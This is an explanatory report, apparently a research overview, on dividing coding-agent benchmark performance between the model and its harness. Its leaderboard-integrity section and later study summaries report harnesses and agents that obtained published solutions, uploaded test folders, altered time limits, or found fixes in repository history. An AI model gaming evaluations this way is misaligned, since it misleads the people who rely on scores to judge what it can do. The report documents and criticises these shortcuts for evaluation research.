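# How much of a coding agent's behaviour comes from the harness and how much from the model

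## What a harness is and what it means to divide credit

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work in a repository, such as finding bugs, editing files and running tests. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. The model only turns text into more text. It remembers nothing between calls and cannot open a file or run a command on its own. The software around the model, called the harness, handles memory, files and commands. In *How coding agents work*, the programmer Willison summarizes a coding agent as a model, a system prompt (standing instructions sent with every call) and tools, all in a loop.

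Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that researchers use "scaffold", "harness" and even "agent" for the same thing. In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, Bui (2026) uses "scaffolding" for what assembles the agent before the first prompt and "harness" for what runs it afterwards. From here on, "harness" covers both.

Dividing credit is hard because nobody sees a model fix a repository without some harness around it. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines an agent as a pair of one model and one harness, so a benchmark score belongs to the pair. People still want to assess the model or the harness separately. A company choosing a model wants to know whether the model's advantage will carry over to its own tools, and a developer wants to know whether a week spent on prompts is worth it.

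### One bug fix, step by step

The documentation in Anthropic's *Agent loop* follows a single request, "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", from start to finish. Claude Code first sends the model the system prompt, the definitions of the available tools and the request. The model replies by asking to run the test command. The harness runs it and sends back the output, which shows three failures. The model then asks to read the source file and its test file, and the harness returns their contents. Next the model asks for an edit and a second test run, and all three tests pass. Finally it replies with plain text and no tool request, which the harness treats as the end of the job. That makes four turns in Anthropic's counting. (OpenAI's engineers call the whole stretch from request to final reply one turn, so turn counts from different products don't compare directly.)

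Almost every step in that story contains a decision that somebody wrote into the harness beforehand.

The first is what to send to the model. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), Codex precedes the user's request with instructions, tool definitions, a message about which files and network access the shell tool may use, any instructions from the user's own files, and a note of the working directory.

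The harness also provides the tools and controls what happens when the model calls one. Claude Code, for example, can run the command, prompt a human for approval, or refuse. After a refusal, the model gets a rejection message and usually tries something else. Users can also attach hooks, small scripts that the harness runs at fixed moments and that can block an action.

The harness also controls how much of the earlier conversation the model sees. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents a deliberately tiny agent called Ark, whose central loop takes 18 lines of code. Ark resends only the four most recent steps, plus a short summary of which files the model has read and what it has searched for. Claude Code lets the conversation accumulate until it nears the limit of the context window (the most text a model can take in at once), then replaces the older part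 with a summary, which may leave out an instruction from early in the session.

Error handling is an easily overlooked part of a harness. If the model's reply breaks the expected format, Ark gives it one chance to correct itself and then quits. Ark also repairs patches in which the model wrote the right code but miscounted the lines in the patch header. Without the repair, Git would reject a correct fix, and a benchmark would record the failure as the model's.

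The last decision is when to stop. Anthropic points out that a cap of two turns would have ended the auth.ts job before the edit. The tests would still have failed, even though the model would have been just as good at fixing the bug.

How far do real harnesses differ on these decisions? Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and compared them on 12 dimensions in three layers: how the agent decides what to do next, how it reaches files and tools, and how it manages limited resources such as context. Rombaut found five basic loop patterns:

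- act, look at the result, act again (the "ReAct" loop);
- generate code, test it, repair it;
- plan first, then execute;
- make several separate attempts;
- search a tree of alternatives.

Eleven of the 13 agents combine more than one. The number of tools ranges from zero in Aider, where the user picks the files, to 37 in Moatless Tools. Every harness that lets the model choose actions allows it to read, search, edit and execute. Rombaut counted seven strategies for handling a full context window. Mini-swe-agent, a minimal baseline with a single command-line tool, has none and crashes when the window fills. Gemini CLI summarises the conversation, then makes an extra model call to check whether the summary lost anything.

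Rombaut ran no benchmarks, so the taxonomy lists things that could affect an agent's behaviour but doesn't measure their effects. It also leaves out Claude Code, whose source Anthropic had not published. It does show that some harnesses change with the model, which makes it harder to vary the model while holding the harness fixed. Aider has 13 formats for code edits and selects among them by model, and Codex ships different instructions for different models. Running two models in the same harness can therefore mean giving them different prompts.

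### The layers of instruction

The text that reaches the model comes from several authors. In Claude Code the main layers look like this.

| Layer | Who writes it | How it reaches the model | Part of the default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The harness's developer | Ahead of the conversation, with every call | Yes, until a user replaces it |
| Tool descriptions | The harness's developer, plus the makers of any tools the user adds | With the tool definitions | Yes, for built-in tools |
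| Repository files such as CLAUDE.md | The people working on the project | As a message in the conversation | No, though the harness loads them automatically |
| Request | The user | As a message in the conversation | No |

The default system prompt is only the top row; the default setup includes more, and people confuse the two. Anthropic's *Modifying system prompts* explains that the built-in rules for commits and pull requests are in the description of the command-line tool, so they reach the model even if a user removes the whole system prompt. Claude Code also adds reminders during the conversation, including one about adding a "Co-Authored-By" line to commits. If that line still appears with a blank system prompt, an experimenter can't attribute it to the model's training.

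Even within one company's products, two people can truthfully report using the default but have different system prompts. A developer who starts Claude through Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building on top of Claude Code, and leaves the system prompt unset gets a minimal prompt about calling tools. Someone who runs Claude Code from the command line gets the full coding prompt, which in products of this kind can run to hundreds of lines.

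An instruction's position in the prompt also affects its weight. OpenAI ranks the parts of a Codex prompt by role, with system messages weighing most, then developer messages, then user messages. Anthropic delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message right after the system prompt, and according to its documentation, instructions placed there carry slightly less weight. When Codex calls OpenAI's servers, the system message comes from the server rather than the harness, so reading all of Codex's open source code would not reveal everything the model was told.

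### Pass rate, cost and working habits

A harness can change at least three things about an agent, and they need not move together.

The pass rate is the share of benchmark tasks on which the agent's work passes hidden tests, which the agent never sees. On one of Valente's tasks, Ark had to make a small shop program reject orders without a customer or products. Its patch passed every visible test, but when a hidden test used a customer record with no ID, the program raised the wrong type of error and the task counted as a failure.

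Cost means tokens (the word fragments that providers bill for), money and time. The harness has a large effect on cost because each call resends the conversation so far. Providers charge less when the beginning of a prompt exactly matches a recent one, since they can reuse earlier computation. Bolin describes a bug in which Codex lost this discount because it listed the same external tools in an inconsistent order.

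Wang and colleagues' data show on a larger scale that the choice of harness can change token use with little effect on the score, though their tasks were medical. They ran the open-weight model Gemma 4 26B in several harnesses. On clinical calculations, it averaged 0.10 out of 1 in the harness OpenClaw and 0.09 in Codex, but used about 520,000 tokens per task in OpenClaw and about 60,000 in Codex. The choice affected the score more when the task was finding facts in long patient histories, where the model scored 0.57 in OpenClaw and 0.77 in Codex.

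Working habits are how the agent goes about a task, such as whether it runs the tests before declaring success, how many comments it writes and how much code it touches. Some of these come straight from the prompt. Valente noticed the model patching files it had never read, and added a line to Ark's prompt forbidding this. In Claude Code, a custom output style is a saved file that changes the agent's role and tone. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* warns that using one removes, by default, the built-in instructions on code comments, security and running tests before calling the work complete. A user who only wanted to make the agent chattier may therefore also make it check its work less.

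Such an agent won't necessarily fail more tasks. Rombaut cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which prompts that added or removed test-writing changed outcomes by at most 2.6 percentage points.

### Splitting a score into parts

The usual way to divide credit is to write each result as a sum:

**score = average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + task effect + chance**

The average in this formula is the mean score over every model and harness in the study. A model's effect is how far its own mean, taken across all the harnesses, differs from that average, and a harness's effect works the same way across models. The interaction is the difference between a particular pair's score and what those two effects predict. The task effect reflects that some tasks are harder for every model and harness. Chance is the variation between repeated runs with nothing changed. Wang and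 colleagues average over the tasks first, so they leave out the task term. Hardy and colleagues include it, and also allow for tasks that happen to suit one model or one harness.

Suppose two models are each paired with the same two harnesses, and every pair attempts the same tasks often enough for chance to average out. **The pass rates in this example are invented.**

| Invented pass rates (%) | Harness X | Harness Y | Mean |
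|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Model B | 56 | 60 | 58 |
| Mean | 63 | 55 | 59 |

The model effects are +1 for A and −1 for B. The harness effects are +4 for X and −4 for Y. With those effects alone, A in X would score 59 + 1 + 4 = 64. It actually scores 70, so the interaction for that pair is +6. The same calculation gives −6 for A in Y, −6 for B in X and +6 for B in Y.

Model A beats model B by 14 points in harness X but trails it by 10 in harness Y, so which model is better depends on the harness. Averaging the two results puts A ahead by 2 points, which doesn't match the difference in either harness.

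Statisticians turn effects into percentages by squaring them and adding up the squares over the cells. That gives 4 for the models, 64 for the harnesses and 144 for the interaction, out of a total of 212. Wang and colleagues define the "harness share" as the harness effect plus the interaction, which is 98% here. But the interaction belongs to the model as much as to the harness, and counting it on the model's side instead gives the model a share of 70% from the same four numbers.

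If we replace B with a much weaker model C, also invented, that scores 30 in X and 10 in Y, the interaction vanishes and the harness share drops from 98% to 20%. Model A still gains 20 points from moving to harness X, but the harness share fell because the models now differ more from each other. A study of closely matched frontier models will therefore tend to find a larger harness share than one that includes a weak model. The choice of harnesses and tasks also affects the share. For example, a task that every model-harness pair passes contributes no variation to divide. Any percentage credited to the harness therefore applies only to a particular set of models, harnesses and tasks. The number of points a specific model gains from a specific harness swap is a safer figure to rely on.

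Real tables can look like the invented one, though they are usually noisier. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test of three models in four harnesses on customer-service tasks. GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 in one harness, tied with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 in another and came last in a third. But each model-harness pair ran 15 tasks only once, and several scores differed by a single task, so a rerun could plausibly have changed the rankings.

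Wang and colleagues worked with far more data. They ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for a total of 8,025 runs. The harness and the interaction together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores, and no harness was best throughout. That figure is solid for those models and tasks, but it may not hold for frontier models fixing code.

 

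How to treat the interaction between model and harness depends on whether a claim is about complete systems or about models alone. Hardy and colleagues analysed how reliably 22 agent benchmarks rank their entrants, on a scale where 1 means the ranking would hold up perfectly under new conditions. For someone choosing a complete product, a good fit between model and harness is part of the product's value, and on the nine benchmarks with the fullest analysis, rankings of complete systems scored between 0.935 and 0.994. For someone ranking the models themselves, the same fit is error, and reliability fell to between 0.148 and 0.841. Adding tasks, even infinitely many, would raise the model figures by at most about 0.10, because the uncertainty comes largely from having tried so few harnesses. They also found that a harness can change which tasks get solved while leaving the total score about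 the same.

Studies draw the line between model and harness in different places. Hardy and colleagues treat one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two different models. In Claude Code, reasoning effort is a harness setting, and the harness picks a level if the user doesn't. Wang and colleagues count output limits and sampling settings as part of the harness. If raising the reasoning effort improves an agent, one study would attribute the improvement to the model and another to the harness.

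## Leaderboards and single-run comparisons

Many people who build coding agents say that the harness matters as much as the model, or more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defends the most careful version of this view, which it calls the Binding Constraint Thesis. The thesis covers models of roughly equal ability on long tasks, where an agent uses tools over many steps and has to recover from errors. The paper argues that switching harnesses then often changes the score as much as switching models does, and sometimes far more.

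Zhang and colleagues base their reasoning on control engineering. The model picks an action, but it receives the result only if the harness passes it on. The harness therefore controls whether a run keeps progressing towards its goal, how fast useful information drops out of the context window, and how many steps pass before a correction reaches the model. A better model makes fewer errors, but it still can't react to an error that the harness doesn't report. Zhang and colleagues add that Anthropic has redesigned parts of Claude Code as its models improved, rather than removing those parts. That counts against the idea that good models will soon need hardly any harness.

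The argument shows that a bad harness can waste a good model, but not how much ordinary harnesses differ. Most of them return error messages straight away, and the model also affects its own context by choosing which files to read, so the size of the effect has to be measured. Zhang and colleagues say they would be refuted by an experiment that varied both the harness and the model, using comparable models on long tasks, and found more variation between the models than between the harnesses.

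### The gaps on public leaderboards

Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line jobs such as compiling software and debugging it. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, and teams can submit any combination of model and harness. Several teams entered Claude Opus 4.6, and in April 2026 its scores ranged from 58% to 82%, according to *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a personal note that calls the model a commodity and ranks Anthropic's own harness among the weakest. *Position* (2026), a paper on the shortcomings of coding benchmarks, draws a more cautious conclusion, that differences in model capability can't explain the spread because every entry used the same model.

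*Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the June 2026 Benchmark Landscape* (2026) reports a smaller gap between harnesses. In June, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on version 2.1 in Codex and 76.4% in Terminus 2, a generic harness from the benchmark's makers.

Zhang and colleagues' best leaderboard example is SWE-bench Pro, a set of 1,865 software tasks from the data company Scale AI. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in Scale's standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the first- and sixth-place models in the standard harness.

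That comparison favours the harness, because the top six models on any leaderboard are bound to be close together. The figures also come from Morph, a company that sells add-ons for coding agents. By September, Morph (2026) listed a best score of 61.5% in Scale's standard setup and 89.9% among results that developers reported themselves. That 28-point gap is weak evidence about harnesses, because Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got the first score and Claude Opus 5.5 got the second. Scale also marks its top three public entries as mini-SWE-agent runs, so even the "standard" results don't all use the same setup.

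*The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) collected 64 pairs of scores from nine benchmarks, each pair showing one model in two harnesses. The median gap was 15.6 points. The largest was 48 points, for OpenAI's small model o4-mini, which scored 6% in a generic harness and 54% in one built for software repair. But for some leaderboards Donahue compared each model's best and worst harness, which gives the widest possible gap. In 36 of the pairs, one harness was built for the benchmark and the other was generic, and the model scored higher in the specialised harness in 34 of them. The median therefore mostly measures the advantage of a tailored harness. Someone choosing between Claude Code and Cursor, both made for general coding, should expect a smaller gap. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects for which many specialised harnesses already exist, the median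 gap was 10 points.

### Estimating effects from a patchy table

Each team enters only the pairs of model and harness it chooses, so most possible pairs are missing from a leaderboard. To estimate the separate effects of the model and the harness, a statistician has to link the entries through the models and harnesses they share.

In an invented example, model A scores 70 and model B scores 60 in harness X, while B scores 50 and model C scores 55 in harness Y. B scores 10 points lower in Y than in X. A simple additive method assumes the same difference for C and estimates that it would score 65 in X, between A and B, even though C never ran there. With a full leaderboard, the method uses all the scores at once to find the model and harness effects that best reproduce them. In the example, the estimate for C assumes that B's difference is typical, so if B happens to suit X unusually well,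 the estimate will be too high.

*How good is your harness?*, an ICML 2026 paper, uses a statistical method to attribute the variation in Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores to models and harnesses. Its main result is that picking the best harness improves scores about as much as picking the best model. It also reports that some harnesses work better with some models than with others, an interaction that can make an additive estimate inaccurate.

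*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which describes a shared system for running agents on many benchmarks, reports a similar analysis in which the model affected scores much more than the harness did. The analysis treats each score as the sum of a constant, a model effect, a harness effect, an adjustment for benchmark difficulty, and chance. The model effects span 0.451 score units from worst to best, 5.2 times the 0.087 spanned by the harness effects. Of the four harnesses, Codex had the highest effect and Terminus 2 the lowest.

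Both results can be right. Teams tune harnesses for Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the top score among many entries is also partly luck. The Harbor analysis covers four widely used harnesses across many benchmarks, where tuning for one benchmark helps little. The analysis also has no interaction term, so if Codex suits OpenAI's models especially well, the calculation has to assign that advantage to Codex or to the models, and the 5.2 figure depends on how it does so.

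### What else differs between two entries

The scores at the top of the Opus 4.6 range reflect deliberate work on the harness. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrites a harness, tests it and analyses the failures. With Opus 4.6, the resulting harness scored 76.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, just ahead of the hand-built Terminus-KIRA at 74.7%. The paper notes that several teams optimise directly for this benchmark. Claude Code has to work in any repository a customer opens, so part of its lower score may come from not specialising in the benchmark's 89 tasks.

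Some entries had more than good engineering behind them. In Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update*, the benchmark's team lists harnesses that gave the model access to answers:

- OB-1 carried encrypted solutions inside its program file. The team removed it, and its maker, OpenBlock, apologised.
- Pilot uploaded each task's test folder during setup. Its maker called this an accident, and the team removed the entry but invited a new one.
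- ForgeCode starts each job by writing a file of notes for the model. In several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in the notes. The team rescored those runs to zero.

Passing runs must now include a full trajectory, and a separate AI system checks them for this kind of shortcut. The ForgeCode case makes it hard to divide credit between harness and model, because the harness did raise the score, but by finding the answer. The higher score is therefore no evidence of how the harness would handle a bug with no published fix.

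Time limits also affect scores. In an earlier incident, Terminal-Bench (2025) replaced OB-1's score with a footnote after finding that OB-1 had changed the time limits, which makes tasks easier. Official entries must now leave the limits on time, processors, memory and storage unchanged and attempt each task five times, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design. But a fixed time limit still affects harnesses differently, since a slow one gets less done in the time allowed.

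In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, found faults in 28 of its 89 tasks and released the corrections as version 2.1. Scores for 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, though the ranking hardly changed. On version 2.1, moving an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus 2 lowered its score by up to 29.9 points. The gap closed when the researchers raised the budget for each task, so the model could solve the tasks in either harness but needed longer in Terminus 2. A developer who can leave an agent running overnight would see most of that gap as a longer wait rather than as more failed tasks.

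The machine that runs the tests also affects the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the least and most resources (p < 0.01). That is nearly as large as the gap between Codex and Terminus 2 in the June figures. Anthropic tried six resource levels, according to ZenML's summary of the experiment, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). Up to three times the specified amount, extra resources mainly prevented crashes unrelated to the agent's work. Beyond that, more resources let agents solve tasks they had previously failed.

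Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, addresses both problems. The Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to set processor and memory limits high enough not to affect scores, and gave every task eight hours, so frontier models now rarely run out of time. If Buchanan and colleagues are right, the gap between Codex and Terminus 2 should be much smaller on this version. The April range for Opus 4.6 no longer applies, because the tasks and limits have changed and the team requires fresh runs.

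Chance can't account for most of the 24-point range. *Terminal Bench leaderboard rankings*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that 24 of 25 gaps between neighbouring entries were statistical noise, but those gaps are small. The agent-design survey found that the larger differences between harnesses far exceed the reported standard errors. It also rejects the view that the harness alone explains performance, since a terminal agent still needs a model that can plan and debug. The harness therefore probably does affect Terminal-Bench scores, but the leaderboard can't separate good general design from tuning, speed and, in a few cases, leaked answers.

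### Running every pair on the same tasks

A controlled experiment avoids several of these problems by giving every model-harness pair the same tasks, machines and time. Zhang and colleagues ran one with three models that had similar scores on a coding leaderboard and three harnesses they built. The minimal harness didn't compress the conversation, retry failed tools or check the model's work. The improved one added compression, simpler tool descriptions and retries. The full one also checked each step, detected loops and could return to an earlier state. Each pair attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice.

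| Pass rate (%) | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Each row keeps the model fixed and changes the harness, and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) within a row averages 18.48. Each column keeps the harness fixed and changes the model, and the variance within a column averages 2.37. Changing the harness therefore produced 7.8 times as much variance, on average, as changing the model.

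Wang and colleagues later proved that the interaction between model and harness contributes equally to both averages in this test, so which average is larger depends only on the separate model and harness effects. The ratio therefore can't show whether some models work better with particular harnesses. To examine that, Zhang and colleagues counted ranking reversals and found that two models swapped places when the harness changed in six of nine comparisons. Two of the six reversals depend on Kimi's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 in the improved harness, which amounts to one attempt in 200.

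The ratio of 7.8 is also largely due to the study's design. The models had similar scores to begin with, while the harnesses ranged from deliberately bare to fully equipped. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the ratio is universal, and choosing similar models was fair because their thesis concerns comparable ones. But few developers choose between a harness with no error handling and a fully equipped one. Moving from the improved harness to the full one raised scores by 9.0 points for GLM-5.1, 5.0 for GPT-5.4 and 1.5 for Kimi.

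Four other experiments used harnesses that people can download. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran seven general-purpose harnesses with three models on 350 real GitHub issues. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran seven harnesses with ten models on 274 workplace tasks, some of them software engineering, and gave partial credit. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on professional work from 55 fields, much of which requires desktop software. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) ran three harnesses with two models on 50 terminal tasks.

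| Experiment | Spread across harnesses, one model (points) | Spread across models, one harness (points) | Runs per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 8.5 to 13.0 | 2.5 to 5.0 | 2 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 10.2 to 24.3 | 17.8 to 33.0 | 3 |
| Yao and colleagues | 5.0 to 9.5 for nine models, 39.2 for the tenth | 11 to 15 in five harnesses, 33 and 46 in the others | 1 |
| Sun and colleagues | 4.9 and 7.2 | 16.8 | 1 or 3 |
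| Vats and Golev | 2 and 8 | 4 to 10 | 1 |

In all four, models usually differ more than harnesses do. The contrast is clearest if we apply the sum-of-squares method from the previous section to two of the tables. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, the harness accounts for 88% of the variation, the interaction for 9% and the model for 3%. In Zheng and colleagues' results, the model accounts for 75%, the harness for 19% and the interaction for 6%. The second calculation leaves out one of the seven harnesses, which an automatic search had tuned on the test tasks. Zheng and colleagues' models differed widely in strength, with averages across the six harnesses ranging from 55% to 78%, and a spread that wide can by itself make the model account for more of the variation than the harness.

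*Doc2Harness* (2026) quotes the June version of *Claw-SWE-Bench*, in which the choice of harness shifted scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. The current version has more harnesses and three runs per harness-model pair, and its widest harness gap is 24.3 points, on the small model Qwen 3.6-flash. Much of that gap comes from one weak harness, GenericAgent. Without it and the tuned version built on it, the gap for Qwen falls to 10.3 points, and the gaps for the two stronger models fall from 10.2 to 4.4 and 5.6. GenericAgent is cheap, though. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it cost $12 to run on all 350 issues, compared with $36 for Hermes Agent, the harness with the highest pass rate.

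*Agents' Last Exam* looks like the best evidence that the model matters more than the harness. Sun and colleagues conclude that, among well-engineered systems, it matters about three times as much. With the harness OpenClaw, 14 models passed between 4.3% and 21.1% of tasks. Five harnesses ranged from 19.1% to 24.0% with GPT-5.5, and three ranged from 13.2% to 20.4% with Claude Opus 4.7. The 3-to-1 ratio does not hold for someone choosing among the best models, because the top five models with OpenClaw are within 7.0 points of each other, which is about the gap between harnesses for Opus 4.7.

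Their harness comparison also leaves out a result from the same table. GPT-5.4 passed 20.5% of tasks in OpenClaw but only 7.2% in Codex, its native harness. A gap that large could come from a fault in the setup or a real mismatch between model and harness. Including this result would have made the harness look far more important.

Yao and colleagues examined their outlier, the small open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. In a sample of Goose runs, the model made 69 calls to tools that didn't exist, and 68 of them were for a file-reading tool. OpenCode has such a tool, but in Goose, models have to read text files through the command line, which other models managed to do. Even when Qwen recovered from the error, it often failed to get back to the task. So part of the 39-point gap came from a missing tool that mattered little to the other models.

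Many of these results come from a single run per pair. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) finds the same weakness in almost all published harness comparisons. Vats and Golev used only 50 tasks, and they calculated the uncertainty in the gaps between harnesses. With MiniMax M2.5, Goose scored 8 points below both of the other harnesses, and the 95% interval for its gap with OpenCode ran from 18 points behind to level. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, no gap exceeded 2 points, which could easily be chance.

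### The adapter between harness and benchmark

A general-purpose harness doesn't automatically produce output that a benchmark can grade. SWE-bench and similar benchmarks require a patch, a text file that lists the changed lines in a strict format. So somebody has to write an adapter, code that gives the harness the task and collects the result.

Zheng and colleagues tested how much this matters by running OpenClaw on GLM 5.1 with two adapters. The bare adapter started OpenClaw in the test environment and had the model write the patch as text. The pass rate was 19.3%. In 69.1% of tasks the patch wouldn't apply, typically because of a wrong line number or a missing line break. The full adapter let the model edit files normally and then generated the patch from the changes. Fewer than 1.5% of patches failed to apply, and the pass rate rose to 71.2%.

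That 52-point difference is larger than any harness gap in the paper's main results, but it comes from the adapter rather than from the model or harness as a user would encounter them. The bare adapter was intentionally crude, and a competent team would notice that most patches were failing, but subtler faults could go undetected. A harness may score low on somebody else's benchmark simply because its adapter is poor, and a reader of the leaderboard cannot tell whether this has happened.

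The test environment can also leak answers. Zheng and colleagues found that many of their tasks came with the repository's later history, including the real fix. After they removed that history, Opus 4.7's score in OpenClaw fell by 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6's by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0. Even with the harness held constant, an experiment can overstate the difference between models if some are better than others at finding the answer in the history.

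### Six models in Cursor and in their native harnesses

Endor Labs, which sells security tools for AI-written code, runs a leaderboard that has tested the same model in two harnesses. It gives agents 200 tasks from Python projects that once had a security flaw, and checks whether the new code works and whether it is safe. *GPT-5.5 Sets a New Code Security Record with Cursor, not Codex* (Plate, April 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 produced working code on 87.2% of tasks in the commercial harness Cursor but on only 61.5% in OpenAI's Codex. Its scores for safe code were much closer, at 23.5% and 20.1%.

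Endor Labs later rescored its results. Its *Recall not reasoning* reports errors in the security scoring and cases where a model had reproduced the published fix from its training data. The revised GPT-5.5 figures in the company's *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* are 84.9% and 62.6%, so the gap remains at 22 points. The revision lowered Opus 4.7's scores in both Cursor and Claude Code by about 11 points, three times the difference between the two harnesses.

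| Model | Working code in Cursor (%) | Working code in native harness (%) | Cursor's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9 | 62.6 (Codex) | 22.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.6 | 59.8 (Claude Code) | 12.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9 | 78.2 (Claude Code) | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.9 | 76.5 (Claude Code) | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.4 | 73.7 (Claude Code) | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.1 | 83.2 (Claude Code) | −20.1 |

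Each pair of model and harness attempted each task once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The large ones have various causes. GPT-5.5 in Codex failed 30 tasks that at least one other pair solved. GPT-5.4 in Codex failed 16 of the same tasks, so Plate suspects a general weakness in Codex. That is plausible, but the two models could also share a weakness, since they are successive OpenAI models.

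*Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) attributes the gap for Fable 5 to the harness, not the model. One example shows how a harness rule can change the code. The task involved a file store that must never reach outside its own folder. In Claude Code, the model first wrote a version with the right check everywhere it was needed, but the harness rejected it because the model hadn't yet read the file it was about to overwrite. The model then rewrote the whole file and left out one of the checks. In Cursor, the final code included that check. However, Cursor was serving a mix of "thinking" and "no-thinking" variants of Fable 5 during the test, so the two harnesses weren't running exactly the same model configuration.

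Cursor led with every earlier Claude model in the table, but choosing it for Sonnet 5 on that record would have been a mistake. Sonnet 5 reversed the order because it ran out of time more often in Cursor. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Sonnet 5 with Cursor*, found that 65 of 200 tasks hit the time limit at the first attempt in Cursor, against 20 in Claude Code. On tasks that finished in both, the model took a median of 46 turns in Cursor and 32 in Claude Code, at nearly the same speed per turn. It also tended to start editing late, so 32 of the runs that timed out had produced no patch.

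By September, a model running in its native harness led the leaderboard. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 in Claude Code scored 87.2% for working code and 37.4% for safe code. The safety score was nearly double Fable 5's in the same harness three months earlier, a larger gain than Fable 5 got from moving to Cursor.

### Tokens and money

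Vats and Golev's best-known result is about token use. They gave their three harnesses nearly identical system prompts, so the harnesses differed mostly in tools, context handling and the control loop. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose passed 48% of tasks and OpenCode passed 50%, but Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many. Goose had a limit of 40 turns and OpenCode had none, but they averaged a similar number of turns.

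The ratio of 40 is probably too high. Spread over all 50 tasks, Goose's total is about 13,500 tokens per task, or 750 per turn, which seems too few to cover a system prompt and the resent conversation. Vats and Golev used a different kind of token counter for Goose than for the other two harnesses, and they list this difference among the likely causes of the gap. A counter that missed most of the resent text would produce such a low total. Yao and colleagues, using other models and tasks, recorded averages of 249,000 tokens per task for Goose and 331,000 for OpenCode, a ratio of only 1.3.

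There is better evidence for differences of about threefold in dollar cost between harnesses. On *Agents' Last Exam*, GPT-5.5 cost about $570 in Codex and $180 in Cursor, with pass rates of 24.0% and 20.7%. Spending more didn't reliably improve results. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol cost almost three times as much in the harness Nanobot as in OpenClaw, but fully completed 24.8% of the general tasks in Nanobot and 31.0% in OpenClaw.

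## Harness swaps measured against reruns

Coding agents give different results even when nothing has changed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open-weight models in two harnesses, running each setup ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the setup.

Some of the variation between reruns comes from sampling, since a model normally picks each token partly at random. Turning sampling off didn't make the runs repeatable, because rounding errors vary with how the server batches its work. A tiny early difference can decide the outcome. Two runs of Qwen3-32B on a task from the web framework Django began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its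 patch in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. Two single runs of one agent would therefore differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues give a formula for how many runs a comparison needs:

**runs per version = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ difference)²**

The factor of 2.8 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it takes nine runs of each version to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement, but most harness comparisons use only one or two.

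### Seven models in three harnesses

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han compare the effect of swapping harnesses with the variation between reruns. They ran seven models, from small open-weight Qwen models to Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, all in their default configurations. They divided SWE-bench Verified into a hard set of 45 tasks, which human annotators expected to take more than an hour each, and a large set of 447, of which they could score 445. All seven models attempted the hard set and four attempted the large one.

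The agents had no internet access. In early runs that allowed it, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts, so Liu and Han threw those results away.

They then compared pairs of runs and counted the tasks that passed in one run and failed in the other. They also measured the overlap in the source files the agent edited, dividing the number of files edited in both runs by the number edited in either, so 1 means identical sets.

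| What changed between the two runs | Tasks with a different outcome (hard set, median) | Overlap of edited files |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a rerun) | 13% | 0.80 |
| The harness | 13% | 0.79 |
| The model | 26% | 0.74 |

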